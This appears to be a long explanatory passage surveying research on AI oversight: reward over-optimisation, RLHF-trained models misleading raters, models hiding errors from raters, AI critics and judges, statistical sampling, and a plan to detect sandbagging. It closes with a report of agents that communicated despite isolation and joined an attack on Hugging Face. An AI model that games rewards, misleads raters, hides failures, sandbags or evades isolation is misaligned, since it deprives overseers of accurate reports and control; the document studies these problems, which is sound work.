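In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Using human judgements would have required a huge number of labels, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true objective. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

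They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

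Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises to 0.90 at n = 10 and peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. By n = 60,000 it falls to 1.16, although the reward model's own score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

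Part of the gap between predicted and true reward comes from noise. If the predicted reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, choosing the output with the highest predicted reward partly selects for errors that happen to be high. When the true rewards and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any predicted gain is real. Noise of this kind would slow the rise in the true reward but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the errors don't meet these assumptions, or that something else also contributes.

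More labels and larger reward models both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted choices little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

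Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of feedback limits the useful amount of optimisation. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The returns on feedback also diminish quickly. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

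Their experiments covered that same range, with a 70-billion-parameter model providing the labels. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two, but it clearly rules out gains proportional to M or to its square root. The pattern was much the same in a separate test where about a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the formula with human preferences. Their theory also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how much choosing them actively could improve on the limit.

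Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by penalising the policy for moving too far from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. To stop at the right moment, developers need some careful judgements of the policy's latest outputs, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

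Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons let people mark down such behaviour as it appears. Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced the damage, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that it did not eliminate reward hacking.

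The damage can be hard to see from the reward alone. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, the judge often preferred the new policy's answers to the original's in more than 90% of comparisons, while accuracy on standard tests sometimes fell by more than 10 percentage points.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Over-optimisation exploits errors in the reward model, and the remedies assume that people would recognise the bad outputs if they saw them. If people approve wrong answers, a reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will reward those answers. Collecting more comparisons from the same people will not fix this, because the model will get better at predicting their mistakes.

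*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this effect. The study used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, which the training did not use.

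Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other from the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their raters, who mostly relied on a few simple tests. The reward agreed with individual raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

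They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task and did not tell the raters whether an output came from before or after the training. They paid raters more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
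|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. In each case, more than 70% of the raters made more errors after the training than before it, and with the first reward model their verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss. The raters put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the newer programs and wrote slightly more tests.

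The trained models' errors were harder to notice. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started by arguing for one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled, so the students tended to run tests instead of reading the code. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote.

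Giving raters more time may not be enough to solve the problem. The first reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, yet it produced the largest rise in the error rate. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

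When models were rewarded for true correctness instead, they gave more correct answers and misled the raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, but true correctness can be rewarded only where somebody already knows the right answers. Elsewhere, raters need help, such as AI-written critiques or recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate work they could not judge alone.

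All this evidence comes from two tasks and models that are small by current standards. Wen and colleagues did not test how more expert raters would change the results.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful expert can approve bad work without seeing the evidence that it is bad. The user of the cleaning robot sees a clean floor but not what is under the rug. The user of a software agent may see only a short summary of the thousands of commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in such cases.

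In their main example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about it, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

Whether the assistant learns to hide errors depends on how suspicious the rater is. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −2, a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt at 0. A log that shows no errors could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 20%, they will value this log at −1.2 and prefer it to one that shows a failure, so training will teach the assistant to hide its errors. The rater would prefer the log that shows the failure only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure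 was above one in three.

Too much suspicion from the rater causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce the log anyway.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by making the rater overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They proved that the policy that looks best to the rater must show at least one of these behaviours if it is not truly the best, the truly best policy does not also look best, and what the rater sees depends entirely on what happened. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

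Lang and colleagues propose a reward model that takes into account what the rater saw and probably believed, rather than assuming that the rater judged what really happened. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour every time, while the modified version learned the right behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the reward model could not learn from the rater's choices how much the rater would object to the suppression. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case could also have led the model to learn the wrong behaviour.

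The modified method received an exact description of a simulated rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. However, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in this description cause only small errors in the result, as long as the feedback is otherwise enough to identify what the rater wants. They also suggest combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on the full record, or letting raters question the system about what they could not see.

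Penalties for bad behaviour have the same weakness if they depend on what a rater notices, because they also reward the model for avoiding detection. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 study, claimed in his Hinton Lectures that penalising cheating sometimes makes AI models cheat more subtly instead of stopping. The studies by Wen and Lang support this indirectly, since rewarding models for avoiding visible errors led to errors that people could not see. But neither study penalised deliberate cheating, and the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness misled people less. A penalty based on an accurate check may therefore work as intended.

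## AI critics and written principles as help for human raters

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had no help finding flaws in a model's answers. AI can help in two ways. An AI critic points out possible flaws in an output, and a person decides whether they are real. An AI judge gives the verdict itself, following principles or a scoring guide that people wrote, and developers train on its verdicts.

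### Finding flaws in summaries

Critics are useful if checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, which a model's summary places in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game, and a reader can confirm this from the story's last words, which name Minecraft.

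Researchers at OpenAI collected more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 passages. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of a passage. People wrote example summaries and critiques, and a language model learned to imitate both. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques than when they worked alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead the reader, and people with the critiques found it 50% more often.

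Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model. They used about as many model critiques as the number of flaws that people found without help. If a person alone finds ten flaws, a person with the critic reports about 15, roughly ten from the model and five of their own. These figures suggest that a critic replaces some human searching as well as adding to it. They don't prove that people searched less carefully, because the person would presumably have found some of the model's ten flaws anyway.

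Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore rate an answer as probably flawed but fail to explain the flaw to the overseer.

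### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the idea on code from ChatGPT's training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted parts of a program and commented on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out that folders with similar names could get past the check.

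OpenAI trained CriticGPT with human feedback, so the critic could learn to report nonexistent bugs if raters rewarded critiques for sounding convincing. To reduce this risk, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained on those comparisons performed worse.

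McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on more inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already noticed. They compared it with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on natural ones. The model also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. They add that some people could surely outperform the model.

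CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false alarms and trivial complaints, and the developers could adjust the balance. For each program they sampled 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The right setting depends on whether missing a bug is worse than spending a reviewer's time on false alarms.

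The researchers tested people and the critic together by giving contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The combined reviews were more thorough than those the contractors wrote alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own reviews and included fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore seem to have contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

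CriticGPT doesn't necessarily relieve the shortage of reviewer time. A reviewer who spends 50 minutes on each program can cover 36 programs in a 30-hour week. CriticGPT can improve those 36 reviews, but the reviewer can cover more programs only if reading and checking its comments takes less time than reviewing the code unaided.

### When help makes a reviewer worse

The programs in both of CriticGPT's test sets had known bugs. In ordinary work many programs are sound, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of the buggy programs and 20% of the sound ones. It will raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. A reviewer who finds that about five in six alarms are false may start dismissing alarms without checking them, including some of the 40 correct ones.

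A reviewer can also trust the critic too much and assume that code is fine if the critic hasn't flagged it. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60 of 100 bugs, and a critic finds 50. If both search properly and their misses are unrelated, together they find 80. If the reviewer only checks the critic's comments, they find at most 50, fewer than they would have found alone. In the CriticGPT experiment, the critic was better than the contractors at finding bugs, so they lost little by relying on it, but an expert who relied on a weaker critic could find fewer bugs than they would alone.

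Researchers call this excessive trust automation bias. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists it and approval fatigue among the main problems of systems that keep a person in the loop. In approval fatigue, people approve requests with less and less care because there are so many. The survey doesn't measure how common either problem is.

At the software firm that He and colleagues followed, human comments on code changes became rarer as automated reviews spread. Reviewers may have relied on the automated reviews, or they may have run out of time, since the number of changes per reviewer also roughly doubled. To find out which, a company could insert harmless bugs into some changes, as OpenAI's contractors did, and compare how many its reviewers catch with and without the automated review. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own concerns before they see the automated review.

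### Constitutional AI

When an AI critic helps a human rater, the rater still makes every judgement. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a way to train a harmless assistant without people labelling which answers are harmful. Instead, people write a short list of principles, which the paper calls a constitution, and an AI system applies it.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model that has already learned to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model explains how. The developers then show the model its answer and one of the principles, and ask it to explain how the answer violates that principle and then rewrite it. They can repeat this with other principles. Finally, they train a model to give the rewritten answers directly.

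The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. An AI judge receives the prompt, both answers and a principle, and estimates which answer fits the principle better. These judgments replace human comparisons about harm. Developers then train a reward model on them and on human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the training works as it does with human feedback.

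Anthropic's aims in the paper included using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems and getting rid of evasive answers. It wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request. Written principles also make the aims of training easier to inspect and change. After adopting a new policy on medical advice, developers who rely on human labels might have to collect thousands of comparisons again, while those using an AI judge can edit the principle and rerun the comparisons.

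People choose and word the principles, select the prompts and compare answers for helpfulness, and developers can test the finished model. But in the basic procedure, nobody checks whether the AI judge applied a principle correctly in a particular case. If the judge treats any mention of medication as dangerous advice, that misreading will appear in thousands of labels, and the reward model will learn it. Human raters make mistakes too, but mistakes that differ between raters partly cancel out, while a single judge's misreading doesn't. Publishing the constitution would not reveal the error, because the principles themselves could be sensible. Developers can look for such errors by comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human labels.

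### Scoring guides as rewards

A general principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" leaves a lot to the judge. A scoring guide, or rubric, leaves less, because it lists separate criteria for a particular task and says how much each is worth. Developers now also use such guides to produce rewards for training. An expert writes the criteria, an AI judge decides which of them an answer meets, and a program adds up the points:

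reward = points earned ÷ maximum points

A doctor writing a scoring guide for a question about sudden chest pain might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance, three for asking about current medication and two for explaining the warning signs. An answer that does only the first and last earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The doctor writes the guide once, and the judge can apply it to thousands of answers, which can help when expert time is the main limit. The guide also lets people without medical training use some of a doctor's knowledge, provided some doctor knows what a good answer must contain.

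The judge may apply a criterion wrongly, but the guide can also be incomplete. An answer that meets all three criteria but recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller still scores 1.0, because the guide doesn't mention doses. As with the cleaning robot and the vase, adding a penalty for dangerous doses would fix this omission but not others. Once training begins, no one has to read the answers that score 1.0, so these omissions can go unnoticed. Experts should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers.

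### Do the helper and the system share blind spots?

The main objection to AI critics and judges is that they resemble the systems they check. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers in every 100, and a judge misses 20% of errors on a general test. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the judge accepts only two of the ten wrong answers. But if both learned from similar text, the false belief behind a model's wrong answer may also lead the judge to accept it. If the judge misses 80% of this model's errors, it accepts eight. The general test would not reveal this higher miss rate. Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

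Saunders and colleagues deliberately made their critic similar to the summariser by training one model to do both jobs. They expected that the model could then detect as a critic any mistake it could detect as a summariser. This is a good design for catching flaws that a system can detect in its own answers but doesn't report. It doesn't help with errors that the model can't detect in either role.

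CriticGPT's results show that the overlap isn't total. The model was trained from the same network as the version of ChatGPT in the experiments, yet it caught bugs in ChatGPT's code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

The tests with known bugs are weaker evidence about shared blind spots than they seem. People wrote the inserted bugs, so these had little to do with a model's own misconceptions. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT, but the test included only those that a human rater had already noticed. Both sets lacked the errors that matter most here, which are those that fool both people and models. The search through supposedly flawless data came closer to testing for such errors, but it could count only the ones that CriticGPT found.

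A judge may also favour its own answers or those of closely related models, a tendency called self-preference. Contractors in the CriticGPT study showed a similar bias, rating their own descriptions of bugs more highly than independent raters did, so McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluation. In Constitutional AI, the judge compares two answers from the same model, so neither has an advantage because of which model wrote it. The judge may still prefer the answer more typical of its own family of models.

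Researchers need human labels to measure self-preference, since a judge may rate its own model's answers highly simply because they are better. Suppose the judge scores its own model's answers eight points higher than careful human raters do, and another model's answers two points higher. The extra six points suggest self-preference. Researchers can use the same labels to measure correlated error, by checking whether the judge misses more of its own model's mistakes than of another model's. Both measurements depend on people recognising the right answer, so they are hardest to make on the tasks where overseers most need help.

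### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

A critic comments on one output at a time, but an overseer may want to know how a system behaves in general. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for a model that answers questions about another model's general behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the plan in July. An overseer might ask when the other model sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability), or whether it has an aim it would deny if asked.

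The assistant would turn the question into a Python program that anyone can run. To test for sandbagging, for example, the program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. An AI judge rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging. The assistant would look for kinds of task where this happens and return them with the program, an explanation of why the program fits the question, and records of the runs.

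To train the assistant, Transluce wants to turn experiments from about 10,000 research papers into 100,000 such programs and run each on about 10,000 inputs. This would produce a billion records, and the assistant would learn to predict some of the results in them from others. In the sandbagging program, the result appears before the description of the tasks, so a model that predicts what comes next must work out which kind of task could have led to that result.

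Reinforcement learning follows, because rare behaviour is hard to find by prediction alone. The assistant proposes a distribution Q of prompts and responses that should show the behaviour in question. Its reward is the average over Q of

log P₀(prompt) + log Pₛ(response | prompt) − log Q(prompt, response) + λ × judge's verdict

Here P₀ measures how natural the prompt is, and Pₛ how likely the model under study is to give that response. The third term rewards variety, and λ sets the weight of the AI judge's verdict. Without Pₛ, the assistant could write responses that the judge scores highly but the model under study would never produce. In the last stage, people write their own questions and rate the assistant's programs, explanations and answers. Other people then check whether the programs capture the meaning of the questions.

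Transluce argues that its training data can never be wrong, because each record contains what really happened when the program ran. That is true of the program's output, but the program may not answer the overseer's question. The sandbagging example has this problem. The program calls for ratings from 0 to 10, but a footnote defines every judge's output as a number between 0 and 1. Read literally, the footnote means the gap could never exceed 1.5, so the program would clear every model. The error is easy to fix, but only if someone notices it. Many of the programs also rely on AI judges, so a record may only show what a judge concluded about a reply. If the judge shares a blind spot with the model under study, running the program again won't expose it.

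A reader commenting on Transluce's earlier post, *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, asked how to train oversight models on problems whose answers nobody can easily verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. The reader also asked how well these models would withstand optimisation. A system trained to satisfy an oversight model might learn to deceive it. Using the oversight model only for audits would give the system fewer chances to learn this, but developers would lose a source of training feedback.

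The July document contains no results, and its worked example, in which the judge's score rises from 0.09 to 0.66 over three attempts, is imaginary. Transluce planned to start with single tasks and models of about one to eight billion parameters, and to scale up only if training on many tasks also improved performance on each. According to Transluce's *Research* page, the oversight models are still in training. By early November 2026 the page listed three further reports from this programme, on prompting a model to produce an exact string, interpreting the internal activity of very large models, and predicting the effects of further training. Each covers one of the narrower skills that the general assistant would need.

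## Checking a sample and estimating the rest

A reviewer who can check only 300 of a system's 10,000 weekly actions can still learn something about the other 9,700 by picking the 300 at random.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose the reviewer finds no faults in the 300 actions. If a share p of all actions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

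If 1% of a system's outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no faults, and the chance is smaller for higher fault rates. A reviewer who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore take 1% as a 95% upper bound on the fault rate. For other sample sizes n, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound when the sample contains no faults.

A fault rate of 1% would still mean 100 faulty actions a week. That may be acceptable if the faults are badly worded emails, but not if they are deleted databases. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without finding a fault. This reviewer would need 100 weeks, and if the developers updated the system in the meantime, the earlier checks would be little evidence of the new version's fault rate. If exactly one of this week's actions is disastrous, the sample has a 3% chance of including it, and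 even then the check will probably come too late to prevent the damage. Preventing rare, severe harm therefore requires checking actions before the system takes them.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who notices half of them can rule out only fault rates above about 2%, rather than 1%.

Targeted sampling finds more faults than random sampling when faults leave clues. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and eight of them are among the 500 actions that delete files or change permissions. Checking 300 of those 500 would find about five harmful actions on average, while 300 random checks would usually find none. However, the targeted sample gives no information about the other 9,500 actions, which may contain faults nobody thought to look for. The reviewer could spend 240 checks on the suspicious actions and 60 on a random selection of the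 rest, but if those 60 found no faults, the reviewer could conclude only that the fault rate there is probably below 5%. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for auditing AI research. Random selection lets auditors track trends, and selecting work that shows signs of risk helps them find problems early when failures are rare.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

An AI judge can score all 10,000 actions, but its average score may be wrong. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and mistakenly passes 30% of bad ones. A system that is right 60% of the time would score 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge overstates the weaker system's accuracy, understates the stronger one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18. Scoring more answers would not remove these errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*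 (2025) derives the accuracy above which a judge's scores become too low instead of too high, which is 75% for this judge.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct such scores with a small number of human labels. The estimate is

judge's average over all cases + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the checked cases

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 cases. People check a random 400 and pass 84% of them, while the judge passes 91% of the same 400. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on the checked cases, so the estimate for all the cases is 92% − 7% = 85%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

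The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the human–judge differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number that the judge scored. The second term is small when N is large, so the precision depends mostly on how consistent the judge's errors are. Suppose the judge's only errors on the 400 cases were to pass 28 that people failed. The interval is then about ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.6 for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 790 human labels.

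If the judge instead passed 48 cases that people failed and failed 20 that people passed, it would still overstate the pass rate by 7 points on average. But the interval would widen to ±4.0 points, which is wider than using the human labels alone. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor λ wherever they appear in the formula fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.3, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 424 human labels without the judge, instead of 400.

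The method from Angelopoulos and colleagues needs no assumptions about how the judge works. But in the basic version, the checked cases and the rest must come from the same population, and the judge must not have been trained on the checked cases. If reviewers check only the cases that look easy, the correction will be wrong for the others. The method also treats the human verdict as the truth. If raters approved many wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, it would give a precise estimate of human approval rather than correctness.

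An AI judge's scores need a separate correction for each system it evaluates. In one test on law questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that uncorrected scores substantially overstated the accuracy of both models being compared. With one of the two judges, the errors were nearly equal, so the estimated difference between the models was correct by coincidence. Across the subjects tested, the most consistently reliable method was a version of prediction-powered inference that used separate human labels for each model.

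Better judges reduce the need for correction but don't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order in which judges saw two answers. The weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts, and one of the strongest still changed 14.7%. Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little. Going from one vote to five raised the weakest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its votes tended to be wrong on the same questions.

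### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that combining n human labels with a judge's verdicts can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. An AI judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many cases it scores.

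Suppose, for example, that a system fails on 5% of cases and the judge is wrong on 5%. If the judge catches every failure, all its errors are false alarms, so half the cases it flags are not failures. Then ρ² is about 0.47, and each human label is worth at most 1.9 labels used without the judge. If some of the judge's errors were missed failures instead, each label would be worth less.

The proof assumes that every verdict is a pass or a fail, that people check a uniformly random sample, that the judge agrees with them at least half the time, and that the estimate must be unbiased. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that the judge's accuracy can be compared with the system's. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference.

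In their experiments, the saving was usually smaller than the limit. They tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. Pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of a human label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When the judge gave probabilities, the value also slightly more than doubled for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

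A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. The best opportunities are tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as writing a fast program, which can be checked by timing it, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues also tried dividing the cases into groups before sampling, but for leading models this rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

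The limit applies in the situation Bowman and colleagues had in mind, where the system may be better than its overseer. Uncorrected scores are also especially misleading in that situation. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, a system loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that this can completely reverse the ranking of systems that are all better than the judge.

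High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge is useful either. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer will agree with people 95% of the time and save them no work. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to inexpert human raters, so replacing the AI judge with cheap crowdworkers would not avoid it.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

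All these corrections need people who can recognise a right answer, but some questions span too many fields for any one expert. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to a different expert's field. For each question, somebody picks one of the K experts at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the correct answer is known. If the expert says no, one wrong option is ruled out, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The choice of expert does not depend on the system's own answer.

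Among the questions where the expert said no, a correct answer from the system can never be the option ruled out. A wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being that option. Multiplying the share of the system's answers that experts ruled out by K − 1 therefore gives its error rate:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers ruled out

If there are four options and 6% of answers are ruled out, the error rate is 18% and the accuracy is 82%, and nobody has to know the right answer to any of the questions to work this out.

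Each such label tells the overseer less than a full answer would. To match the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

labels that rule something out, where A is the system's accuracy. This is about 3.4 labels in the example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would be 71. The method therefore works best when there are few options and the system is usually right.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing multiple-choice datasets. They simulated the experts' judgements using the known answers, so the experiments test the statistics but not how real specialists behave. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% on the full set of answers. Estimates from 300 ordinary labels averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Estimates from 300 labels that only ruled out an option averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of about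 8 points. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number that only ruled out an option reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points.

Results were much less stable on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to name a company's industry from 16 options. The estimate averaged 19% with ordinary labels and 11% with the weaker labels, and the weaker-label estimates had a standard deviation of 16 points. That standard deviation fell to about 6 points when Yin and colleagues extended the dataset to 3,269 reports.

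Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy as a training signal. Two programs searched for better ways of organising calls to language models and kept the designs that scored well. These designs beat hand-made ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. Yin and colleagues tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use.

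In a real hospital, it could be hard to keep choosing experts at random. Staff would send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist, not a dermatologist. The experts would then mostly rule out plausible options, the ones a mistaken system tends to choose, so the formula would overstate the system's error rate. Specialists may also be unsure, or their fields may overlap. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions could be put in this form. For example, when a product fails, the engineers responsible for each component could report that the bug is not in theirs.

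### Records too long to read

Sampling can show how common a fault is, but after a serious incident, investigators want to know what happened and why. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

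Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had 1.2 million message board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could read all this in the time available, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse it, often with one AI agent managing many others. The team used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

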